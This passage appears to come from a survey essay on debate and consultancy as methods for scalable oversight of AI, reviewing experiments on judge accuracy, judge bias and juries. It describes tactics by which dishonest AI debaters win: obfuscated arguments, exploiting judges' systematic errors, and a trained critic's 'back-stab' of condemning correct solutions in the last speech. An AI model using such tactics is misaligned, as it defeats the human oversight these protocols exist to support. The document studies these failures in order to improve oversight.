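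Both kinds of advocate became more persuasive with training. The final debater won 82.5% of the time against the version trained only to imitate speeches, and the consultants' win rate rose from 36% to about 50%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during debate training (*p* < 10⁻⁶), on both easier and harder questions, but did not clearly change during consultancy training.

The toy model allows for both the flat result for consultancy and the decline that Khan and colleagues found. Judges in the single consultancies were 68% accurate on average. If accuracy was about that high throughout, the judge went from accepting 54% of correct consultants and 18% of incorrect ones to accepting 68% and 32%. If the toy model starts from the same figures and correct and incorrect consultants gain equal strength until consultants win half the time, accuracy ends at about 70%, close to the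 observed average. This judge began too suspicious, and training stopped at about the point where the toy model predicts the highest accuracy.

If the consultants had kept improving until they won 90% of the time, the toy model predicts accuracy of about 56%. Khan and colleagues measured a similar 54% with very persuasive consultants and a trusting judge. The two studies used different advocates, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that more training could have made these consultants harmful too, unless someone retrained the judge.

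Debate accuracy rose, although the toy model predicts no change when both debaters improve equally, so debaters with the true answer must have improved more. Changes in the speeches help explain this. Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, although their results varied so much that the drop was barely statistically significant. In the final consultant's second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated the first speech.

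Repetition is close to the shared skill in the toy model, because an advocate can repeat a false claim as easily as a true one. Quotation helps an advocate more when the claim is true.

Arnesen and colleagues also tested whether the advocates had learned to persuade judges in general or only the one they trained with. They had untrained GPT-4o judge speeches from different stages of training, then compared the advocates' win rates under the two judges. The correlation was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so the consultants seem to have learned some tricks that worked mainly on their own judge. Both judges came from the same developer, however, and a human judge might agree less with either.

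The evidence against training consultants is weaker than the evidence for training debaters. When consultants learned to give only one speech, accuracy tended to rise slightly with their skill, but the trend was not statistically significant (*p* > 0.15).

### How well selection imitates stronger advocates

Best-of-*N* sampling takes little compute and, like training, moves a model towards arguments that the judge prefers. But it can only choose from arguments that the model already writes. If a model used a deceptive tactic in one argument out of 10,000, the tactic would be available in only about 0.16% of rounds with best-of-16 sampling, however well it worked. Training could make the tactic routine, and debaters can learn to exploit a judge this way. A good result with best-of-*N* is therefore weak evidence about what happens after long training.

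The result also depends on which model selects the arguments. Khan and colleagues repeated their selection with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions, in place of GPT-4-Turbo, but kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Judges were less accurate than when the same model selected and judged the arguments, and accuracy was less clearly related to the debaters' ratings. However, the researchers reused the ratings from the original tournament, which may not have fitted the newly selected arguments. The effect of a mismatch between selector and judge matters to people who want to train models for human judges, because a model standing in for a person will never share all of that person's preferences.

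Kenton and colleagues found weaker trends across their nine tasks. Replacing best-of-4 sampling with a single argument did not substantially reduce the judge's accuracy, although best-of-4 debaters seemed to have higher ratings. The researchers call this a mildly negative sign for debate training, which best-of-*N* sampling is meant to imitate. Their selection was weaker than that of Khan and colleagues, who chose among 16 arguments and had a model of the judge rate each one against a stock reply. Kenton and colleagues chose among 4, and the debater itself, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared them with one another. Accuracy may have changed little partly because this kind of selection doesn't change arguments much.

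The same study rated five debaters, from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4 sampling, in one-speech debates. All five did better when they argued for the truth. On the hidden-text tasks, this advantage was slightly larger for higher-rated debaters, and judges were somewhat more accurate with stronger debaters. On the visible-evidence tasks, the advantage showed no clear trend, and the judge's accuracy barely depended on who was debating. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge who can see all the evidence relies less on the debaters.

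Other experiments on visible evidence had similar results. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* also found that more persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate. In nearly every condition of Elasky and Nakasako's coding and puzzle experiments, judges who saw only the proposed answers did at least as well as judges who also read the advocates' speeches. Where the speeches did harm, judges had become more willing to approve incorrect solutions. More persuasive speeches could easily worsen this problem.

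Elo ratings are an imperfect measure of persuasiveness because they depend on the judge's tastes. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges gave GPT-3.5 lower ratings than its abilities would suggest. In the mathematics experiments, a GPT-3.5-Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5-Turbo debater, while a Llama judge sided most often with a Llama debater. Some of the measured persuasiveness may just be a style that the debater and judge share.

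Training experiments avoid some of these problems, but there are few of them. Before Arnesen's study, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described debates about the same kind of story between versions of Claude 2, with one speech per side. The researchers optimised the debaters with reinforcement learning and best-of-*N* sampling. The debaters gained about 100 Elo points, and the judge's accuracy rose from 73% to 78%. But the researchers also trained the judge, so better debaters may not have caused the whole increase. Arnesen and colleagues count this as work that did not show a significant gain in accuracy from debate training, and present their own result as the first to show one.

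All these trends also come from models that are now old. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* criticizes most published experiments with language-model debaters for the same reason.

### When one side is more capable

The debates that produced the accuracy trends matched each model against a copy of itself, so neither side had an advantage in skill. Supervision may not always be so even. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied games in which a weaker overseer tries to control a stronger system. With a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in their debate game and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three others (a search for hidden code, a social deduction game and a war game). Success rates fell further for stronger systems. These figures show that debate can fail often when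 the gap is large. They don't prove that debate is the best method, because the games differ in difficulty.

The ratings from the story debates suggest that a smaller gap could be enough to reduce the judge to roughly 50% accuracy. If having the truth is worth about 196 points, a dishonest debater rated 196 points above its honest opponent would cancel that advantage. With best-of-16 sampling, GPT-4-Turbo was rated 201 points above GPT-3.5-Turbo.

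## How a dishonest debater beats an honest one

A dishonest debater can also beat an opponent of equal ability. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, the same pool of people argued both sides, and the dishonest side won 24 of 154 debates. Sometimes the honest debater loses by arguing badly, and sometimes because the judge can't check a claim or nobody can find the flaw in the false argument. The judge may also make predictable mistakes that a debater can learn to provoke. More skilful honest debaters would prevent some of these losses but make little difference to others.

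### Evidence that stayed in the story

The table shows the causes Michael and colleagues identified for these losses. A loss could have several causes. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Cause | Share of lost debates | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater left out important evidence | 46% | 11 |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% | 9 |
| Dishonest debater played to a false intuition of the judge's | 29% | 7 |
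| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 6 |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent ("lack of clash") | 21% | 5 |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4 |
| The question itself was faulty | 13% | 3 |
| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 13% | 3 |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 8% | 2 |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 2 |
| Honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it | 8% | 2 |

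Khan and colleagues read every transcript in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In their debates, too, the most common cause was a weak argument for the correct answer, usually because the debater had picked poor quotes.

An honest debater might leave out evidence because they overestimate the strength of their own case. In pilot sessions for the earlier study, this often ended debates too early when the judge couldn't comment. Michael and colleagues suggest that the cause was the "curse of knowledge". Someone who has read the whole story finds it hard to imagine how little two quotations prove to someone who hasn't.

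Honest debaters also said false things, usually because they had misread the story, though at least one lied deliberately, believing it would help. Judges usually turned against anyone caught in an obvious lie, although the rules did not require it. This habit deters lying, but it can also make an honest debater lose because of a mistake. A dishonest debater can exploit it by persuading the judge that the honest side has lied.

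The judges' faults account for 33 of the labels in the table, and the honest debaters' faults for 18. In a third of the lost debates, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could reply. In the debate about "The Cool War", stopping after one round would have given the dishonest debater the win, because the judge was then 70% confident in the wrong answer. The evidence about the stolen car came only in the third round.

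The scoring rule gave judges little reason to hurry. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% confident expects to score −0.47. If another round would raise that confidence to just 92%, the expected score rises to −0.40, a gain larger than the 0.05 penalty for the round. Michael and colleagues suspect that they failed to account for the time and effort of judging another round. They suggest requiring one more round after the first, and another whenever the judge changes sides.

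### Whether skill would cure these losses

Honest debaters lost 11 debates in which they left out important evidence. If better debaters had won all 11, judges would have been right in 141 of 154 debates, or 92%, which is close to the highest accuracy the researchers thought possible. Some of the 11 had other faults too, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

A more serious problem is that dishonest debaters would improve too. The researchers labelled only the debates that the honest side lost, so they counted the honest side's missed chances but not the dishonest side's. In the other 130 debates, a more skilled dishonest debater might have found a more convincing reading of the story. If greater skill let dishonest debaters win 11 of those 130, it would cancel the whole gain.

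Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this, because they would have to invent alternative strategies for the dishonest debater and guess whether the judge would have believed them. Their debaters may have missed the best strategies or given up too easily. Testing AI debaters already trained to be honest could hide the same weakness. Strong dishonest strategies might then appear only in more capable models, before honest debaters had learned to answer them.

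Critics of adversarial courts similarly complain that the more skilled or better-funded advocate tends to win. Using two copies of one model removes that imbalance, but it leaves open whether a skill they share is more useful for defending the truth or for attacking it. On the science-fiction stories, greater persuasiveness favoured the truth, but Kenton and colleagues found no clear trend when judges could see all the evidence.

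### Claims the judge cannot check

An honest debater may know what is wrong with a claim and still be unable to prove it. Khan and colleagues' judges became less accurate when they saw arguments without quotes, even in debates, so an opponent doesn't replace evidence that the judge can check.

If the debater for the wrong answer in "The Cool War" had invented a scene in which Pashkov tells a superior that the Cubans must cause as much trouble as possible, the honest debater would have said that the story contains no such scene. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a real scene. Without verified quotes, the judge would see two debaters accusing each other of lying in both cases.

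Verification also helps only if the judge takes it into account. Khan and colleagues' model judges sometimes treated unverified quotes as genuine despite their instructions. When a judge ignores the label marking a quote as unverified, the debater is not penalized for inventing it.

Quotes suit these stories because a few passages can usually settle the question. Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics. But some knowledge may have no short proof. Michael and colleagues mention expert intuition and patterns learned from many examples. A radiologist who has studied 10,000 scans may recognise a tumour yet be unable to point to a feature that would convince a layperson. In a debate, an opponent could demand such a feature and win when the radiologist failed to produce one.

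### A flaw that nobody can find

In the cases above, the honest debater could at least see the opponent's mistake. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Writeup*, describe debates between people in which one debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. They hoped to find either a mechanism that worked or a dishonest strategy that reliably won. Most of the questions were simple but counterintuitive physics problems, and the format explicitly divided arguments into parts.

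A promising dishonest strategy was to make a long argument with many steps. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could say with confidence which step contained the mistake. Barnes called these *obfuscated arguments*.

Suppose, for example, the question is whether a certain 600-digit number is prime, and it is really the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime with a test that does not reveal its factors. Both debaters have run this test. The judge can divide one number by another but doesn't understand the test.

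The dishonest debater says that the number is prime and offers a proof. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so the debater divides all the candidates up to that point into 100 blocks and makes one claim about each:

1. No number in block 1 is a factor.
2. No number in block 2 is a factor.
3. The same holds for each of the remaining 98 blocks.

If all 100 claims are true, the number is prime. Exactly one is false, because the smaller of the two primes lies in one of the blocks. But each block contains far too many numbers to search, and nobody has a practical way to find the factors of most numbers this large. The honest debater can only guess which block to dispute, and will be wrong 99 times in 100. The dishonest debater then divides the disputed block into smaller ones, and the two repeat this until one candidate is left. The judge tries it, finds that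 it isn't a factor, and accepts the proof.

The false entry in the charity's ledger was easier to expose because the opponent had seen every receipt and always knew which half of the list contained the error. In this case, neither debater knows where the error is, and the dishonest one can win without knowing.

The judge has no simple defence. If an argument stands unless the opponent finds a flaw, the dishonest debater wins. But a judge who distrusts any long argument that might contain a hidden error would also have to reject the same 100-part proof when an honest debater gives it for a number that really is prime.

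Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could report low confidence in such cases, or decide for a side only when it has positively proved its answer. The second policy loses much of debate's appeal, since a debater's failure to refute a claim would no longer count as evidence for it. Obfuscated arguments caused no significant problem in their own debates. But an honest debater could read the whole story in an afternoon, so the result is weak evidence about tasks too large for either side to check completely.

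One such task is reviewing software. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes training in which one model changes a program and another looks for flaws in the change. If the first model wrote needlessly tangled code, the reviewer might be fairly sure that it contained a bug but unable to name an input that triggers it.

### Estimating the steps instead of finding the error

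One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the debaters write out the entire argument in steps a person could judge. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as a significant sacrifice, because in the usual recursive debate, debaters need to examine only a small part of a very long argument. Their *prover-estimator debate* is meant to preserve this advantage.

One side, the prover, gives an answer and divides the argument for it into smaller claims. The other side, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

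In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator can give each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true. The proof needs all of them, and if the chances are independent, the probability that all are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The estimates therefore count against the proof, even though the estimator doesn't know where the factor is. To defend the proof, the prover has to show that one of the estimates is wrong. But if the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, any claim it picks will be true about 99% of the time, as the estimator said, so hiding the error from both sides no longer helps the prover.

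The same method could defeat an honest prover. Suppose the number really is prime, and the estimator again gives each claim 99%. Each estimate is only one percentage point too low, so the prover gains very little by challenging any of them. But together they lower the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the conclusion much. An argument with several independent lines of support can be stable, but a proof that depends on every one of its 100 steps is not. If the assumption holds, the honest side can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. This guarantee doesn't apply when all the arguments for the truth are unstable.

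In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete test of the protocol, using reinforcement learning and language models on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Mistakes that a debater can provoke

A debater can also win by relying on an error the judge makes consistently. *Judge hacking* means learning to do this under training or selection pressure. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate and looks for protocols that would partly correct for it.

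Even a very accurate judge may be vulnerable. Suppose a recursive debate could end on any of 1,000 small questions, and the judge always answers 990 of them correctly and the other ten wrong. If the final question were chosen at random, the judge would be right 99% of the time. But a dishonest debater who can steer the debate to one of those ten could win every time. Asking the judge again would not help, because the answer would be the same.

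Model judges make several known errors of this kind. Khan and colleagues found that their judges favoured longer arguments and answers in certain positions, trusted claims they should have doubted, and were overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the researchers swapped the labels on the two answers. In a quarter of the cases they examined, it did so while remaining more than 98% confident.

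Newer and larger judges are less biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports results on LLMBar, a set of paired answers for testing model judges. Swapping the order of the answers in each pair changed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 12% to 15% of verdicts from several MiniMax models. A measure of bias towards answers padded with harmless filler fell from 0.55 to about 0.13.

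Some of these biases help a liar more than others. When a verdict depends on order, one order gives the right answer and the other the wrong one, so a 12% reversal rate means that at least 6% of verdicts are wrong. But neither side can exploit this if the organiser assigns positions at random, and judging each debate in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did, shows which verdicts to distrust. Length and tone are more dangerous because the debaters control them. A word limit prevents padding, but it's harder to limit how authoritative an argument sounds.

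A judge's tendency to accept or reject solutions can also favour one side. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of solutions and found that 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer. In a debate where one side proposes a solution and the other criticises it, this tendency would help a dishonest proposer. Training can instead make the judge too ready to reject solutions.

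### A critic that learned to condemn correct answers

In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, Wells and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train debaters on competition mathematics. A proposer wrote a solution and a critic attacked it. Both were copies of Qwen3-30B. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether the solution was acceptable. In the longer version, the proposer could reply and the critic then spoke last. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge saw only the proposer's case, and with training that rewarded correct answers directly.

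The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, debate did better than consultancy but worse than direct training on correct answers, as the researchers had expected. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could already recognise almost all correct solutions.

But in the longer debates with the weak judge, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps. It increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. The published transcripts show a two-step tactic, which the researchers call a "back-stab":

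1. The proposer gives a correct solution.
2. The critic opens by saying that the proposal appears correct.
3. The proposer replies, with no real objection to answer.
4. In the last speech of the debate, the critic declares the proposal incorrect.
5. The judge rejects the solution.

The honest side loses this debate without making a mistake, because the critic withholds its attack until the proposer can no longer reply. Wells and colleagues blame the design of the game, which rewards the critic only for persuading the judge that the solution is wrong and always gives it the last word. They suggest penalising a critic when the proposer can show that its objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether such changes would solve the problem or just lead to subtler tricks.

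The proposer kept improving while the judge got worse, perhaps partly because the researchers sampled eight debates per problem and rewarded each proposal relative to the average for that group. If the judge accepted 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, for example, it would reject most correct work, but a correct solution would still receive a higher reward on average than a wrong one. The proposer could keep learning from this difference until the judge rejected everything. Someone who wanted only a better proposer might accept this, but the judge's verdicts would be useless for deciding which solutions to trust.

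The plotted results come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. They present the results as an illustration rather than a ranking of methods.

Longer debates sometimes reduce judge hacking. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) describes experiments on coding, puzzles and formal proofs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters and weaker open models as judges. Selecting arguments for their effect on the judge sometimes led to judge hacking, but extra rounds reduced it. However, the researchers selected arguments instead of training the models, so these debaters had less opportunity to develop a new trick than the debaters Wells and colleagues studied.

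In the same experiments, optimising the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimising both sides. A critic that keeps learning can respond to the proposer's new tricks, but it can also learn to deceive the judge.

### Juries that share a mistake

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), cited by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the danger. Several judges might not all have the same blind spot, but Voudouris and colleagues predict that voting will preserve a mistake if most of the jury makes it.

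Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* models the cases in between using the correlation between judges' errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the majority in this example would be right only 71% of the time.

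The paper's own juries were each made up of repeated votes by one language model. Predictions that assumed the votes were independent were typically wrong by 8 or 9 percentage points, and allowing for correlation reduced the typical error to less than one point. Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that language models share training data and methods. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 questions on which the judging model Jev Choice was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three language models repeated the mistake on 82 of them. A dishonest debater whose argument fooled Jev Choice on those questions could expect to fool the three language models as well.

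Judging a debate several times and taking the majority verdict can still reduce errors. When Khan and colleagues did this with three judgments from GPT-4-Turbo, errors fell by 19%. More votes brought no further gain, as we would expect if the remaining errors were mostly systematic. In consultancy, voting slightly reduced accuracy.

A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, suggests that a critic from the same model family as the judge might miss the same errors. A critic from another family might raise different objections.

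### When the correct minority gives way

Carro and colleagues tested juries of people and of models on their scientific and technological claims. Among people, a majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant, and the researchers describe voting as the best of their group methods.

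Most of the improvement seems to come from the debate rather than the vote. Individual judges, apparently from the same pool, were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so a simple vote added about one point and a weighted vote about four. Voting also lowered the starting accuracy, because somewhat fewer than half of these people were right at first. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

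The model juries were panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each told to hold either a correct or a wrong general belief. Half the panels had a majority of one for the correct belief and half had a majority of one for the wrong belief, so a panel that simply voted according to its instructions would be right about 50% of the time. Three-judge panels were right 53.8% of the time after a simple vote and 55.3% after a weighted one, and neither was significantly better than the vote before the debate. Panels of seven were not significantly better.

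Making the judges discuss the question until they reached a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came from panels that had started with a correct majority. Those panels were right 92.6% of the time before the discussion and 81.9% after it, so a dissenting judge who was wrong sometimes won over the other two.

The judges tended to conform even when they did not have to agree. In panels of three, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. Judges in a correct minority also changed their answer more often than judges in a mistaken one, as the first two rows of the table show.

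| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Mistaken minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Lack of confidence doesn't explain the pattern among the copies of Claude. In one comparison, the correct minority judges were slightly more confident than the mistaken ones (81.5 against 78.7 on a 100-point scale) but gave way more often. After the researchers adjusted for confidence, the difference in how often the two groups gave way could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.22). False arguments may have been more persuasive in these discussions, or the instruction to hold a wrong belief may have had a stronger effect than the instruction to hold a correct one.

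In the mixed panels, mistaken minorities switched to the majority's answer more often than correct ones did. The contrast with single-model panels was statistically significant for panels of seven judges but not for panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven Claude copies fell slightly. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas and started out more accurate, so the experiment can't show that using different models caused the improvement.

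Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a statement to defend, which also made the juries' task easier. The results therefore describe the average false claim in their collection, but a dishonest debater free to choose its own claim could look for one that most of the jury was already inclined to believe.

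## Advocates who choose their own answer

Assigned consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat because half the consultants must defend a wrong answer. Someone who asks an AI model a question usually gets the model's own answer, which is more often right than wrong. *Open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, is therefore a more realistic baseline.

### Why a dishonest adviser might choose the truth

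*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024), the post that introduced the term, argues that letting the consultant choose its answer can be safe even if it wants to deceive the judge. Developers would reward the consultant according to the judge's confidence in its answer, so it should learn to pick whichever answer it can defend more convincingly. If the true answer is easier to defend, the consultant will pick it whatever its motives. After training, the user accepts the consultant's choice without asking the judge.

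When consultants choose which answer to defend, a small advantage for the truth is enough to lead them to the true one. Suppose that on some question the judge would accept the true case 70% of the time and the false case 65% of the time. In assigned consultancy, with each answer equally likely to be assigned, the judge would be right 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. A consultant who can choose, knows these odds and wants to win will always defend the true answer, so the user will always be given that answer.

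By the same reasoning, open consultancy could beat debate when judges are erratic. Suppose the true case averages 51 out of 100 for convincingness and the false case 49, but each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10. A judge who picks the higher-scoring case in a debate will be right only about 56% of the time. A consultant who can't predict the random part will choose the side with the higher average, which is always the true one. Roger acknowledges that this example is somewhat unrealistic because it assumes that hearing the two cases together doesn't change how convincing either one is. In the experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, judges did better when they read two consultants' arguments together than separately.

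The argument fails when the false case is more convincing. If we swap the two acceptance rates, the judge in assigned consultancy is right 47.5% of the time, but the open consultant defends the false answer every time. If both cases are equally convincing, a deceptive consultant can choose the false one and be just as likely to persuade the judge. Roger replies that if the judge can't tell good arguments from bad on some question, the user should flip a coin instead of consulting an AI. But the user would have to know which questions those are, and a judge who has heard a convincing false case may not realise that this is one of them.

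One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments replied to the post that they had meant the even split for comparing protocols, not for actual use of advisers. The researcher added that open consultancy should be compared with an open form of debate, since a model trained to debate would also choose the answer it expected to defend best. In practice, supervisors might also concentrate on questions a model tends to get wrong, where its reliability could be closer to 50%.

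Another commenter doubted that the truth is generally more convincing when the judge hears only one side. A skilled consultant could argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational, or that it is irrational. A non-expert judge might accept whichever argument they heard, but in a debate they would have to compare the two.

### Judges who follow the adviser's choice

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and *open debate*, in which one debater defends the answer it would choose and the other defends the alternative. They reused sessions from their main experiment, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had played the advocates. They first asked the model to answer each question directly, with the source text if there was one. They then kept only the consultancies in which the model had been assigned the answer it gave. In the debates, they labelled the debater defending that answer the *protagonist*.

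Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer on 88% of questions in the hidden-text tasks, 84% in the visible-evidence tasks without images, and 71% in the task with images. In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they accepted the protagonist's answer somewhat less often than in open consultancy when it was right, and much less often when it was wrong.

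These differences did not always make debate more accurate overall, because the protagonist was usually right. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate in open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both protocols, while weaker judges were less accurate in debate.

Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when the consultant would have chosen the wrong answer itself than when the consultant was assigned a wrong answer. They suggest that questions a strong model gets wrong are probably harder than average. Experiments that assign the consultant's answer may therefore exaggerate how often an adviser is wrong but underestimate how often a judge will accept the adviser's genuine mistakes.

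Reusing old sessions also limits the experiment. The judges did not know that the consultant agreed with its assigned answer, so they may have been more suspicious than they needed to be. Nobody had trained the consultant to choose the answer that would persuade the judge, so the results don't test Roger's main argument.

### How reliable the adviser has to be

A judge who is equally likely to accept right and wrong answers adds nothing useful to the adviser's choice. If the adviser is right a fraction *q* of the time and the judge accepts a fraction *w* of its answers in either case, then

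accuracy = *qw* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*)

If the advocate chooses the right answer 88% of the time (*q*) and the judge accepts 90% of the advocate's answers (*w*), whether or not they are right, the judge is right 80.4% of the time. The judge would be right 88% of the time by accepting every answer, because most of the answers the judge rejects are right.

An opponent helps only if the errors it exposes outweigh the doubts it raises about right answers. The rates below are approximate and assumed for illustration, but they fit the pattern that Kenton and colleagues describe:

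- In open consultancy, the judge is right 90% of the time when the adviser is right and 10% of the time when the adviser is wrong.
- In open debate, the judge is right 80% of the time when the protagonist is right and 40% of the time when the protagonist is wrong.

The accuracy of the two protocols is then

open consultancy = 0.90*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*) = 0.10 + 0.80*q*

open debate = 0.80*q* + 0.40(1 − *q*) = 0.40 + 0.40*q*

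| Adviser's own answer is right | Open consultancy | Open debate | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 71% | 67% | 68% | 71% |
| 75% | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| 84% | 77% | 74% | 84% |
| 88% | 80% | 75% | 88% |
| 95% | 86% | 78% | 95% |

With these rates, open debate is more accurate than open consultancy when the adviser is right less than 75% of the time. It is more accurate than accepting every answer only when the adviser is right less than two-thirds of the time. The threshold for beating consultancy depends heavily on the assumed rates. If judges in open debate were right 85% of the time when the protagonist was right, instead of 80%, that threshold would rise from 75% to about 86%. The rates would also change as advisers improved, because the questions they still got wrong would probably be harder for judges too.

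### When the two errors differ in cost

The table treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is *k* times as bad. If the adviser is right 88% of the time, debate leads judges to reject 8.8 more right answers per 100 questions and accept 3.6 fewer wrong ones, so debate is better if *k* is more than about 2.4. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, debate is better only if *k* is more than about 6.3.

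One reason to weight the errors differently is that developers may use the verdicts as rewards in training. Accepting a wrong answer then encourages the model to repeat the mistake. If the judge rejects a right answer, the model loses a reward it should have had, but it can still learn to tell the truth if true answers earn more on average. In the example, an open consultant earns approval 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong, so the verdicts don't reward it for correcting its errors. A protagonist earns approval 80% of the time when right and 60% when wrong. Debate verdicts therefore favour right answers, even where they are less accurate overall.

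Kenton and colleagues conclude that open consultancy with a weak judge risks amplifying a model's mistakes, and that open debate is less likely to do so. However, the right and wrong choices in their data came from different questions. To find out whether a model would gain by lying, we need to know how the judge would respond to both a true and a false answer to the same question.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

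Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, base their measure on that comparison. They argue that judge accuracy can be high even without oversight. In their example, OpenTrust, an AI picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose sides on a sample of school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore be more than 90% accurate on those problems, even though the judge would also believe any lie.

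They also object to assigned consultancy as a baseline. They argue that showing debate beats it amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing a single side that is wrong half the time. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't help researchers choose the best of several protocols.

Their alternative, the *agent score difference*, compares two sessions on the same question. In one, the AI argues for the true answer and the judge gives that answer a probability *p*ₜ. In the other, the AI argues for the false answer and the judge gives it a probability *p*𝒻. The measure is

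agent score difference = log *p*ₜ − log *p*𝒻

If the judge assigns 80% probability to a truthful AI's answer and 60% to a lying AI's answer, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. A positive difference means the AI gains by telling the truth. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge assigns 100% to the AI's answer in both cases. The measure doesn't depend on how often the AI chooses to be honest, which could change as models become more capable.

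Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 of the mathematics problems, each paired with a plausible wrong answer written by a model. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 were the advocates, and some of the Claude advocates had a calculator. The researchers tested two-turn and four-turn versions of consultancy and debate, as well as a protocol called Propaganda, in which the judge reads a single speech and cannot ask questions.

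These experiments used a version of the score that avoids the infinities logarithms can produce. According to the formula given, it equals twice the difference between *p*ₜ and *p*𝒻. The last column of the table gives the results as that difference.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Extra probability the judge gives a truthful advocate's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted judge | 1.24 | 62 points |
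| Propaganda | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

Debate rewarded honesty slightly more than unassisted judging did, and consultancy rewarded it far less. The unassisted judge was a strong baseline because it could already solve many of these problems, so an AI rewarded for agreeing with it has a good reason to give the true answer.

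The large gap between Propaganda and consultancy is more surprising, since the main intended difference is that a consultant can answer the judge's questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that this exchange made the judge easier to manipulate. But some of the gap may come from differences in the instructions. The Propaganda advocates received the debaters' prompt, which said that an opponent would argue for the other answer. The consultants' prompt said that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct and that their sole goal was to convince the judge.

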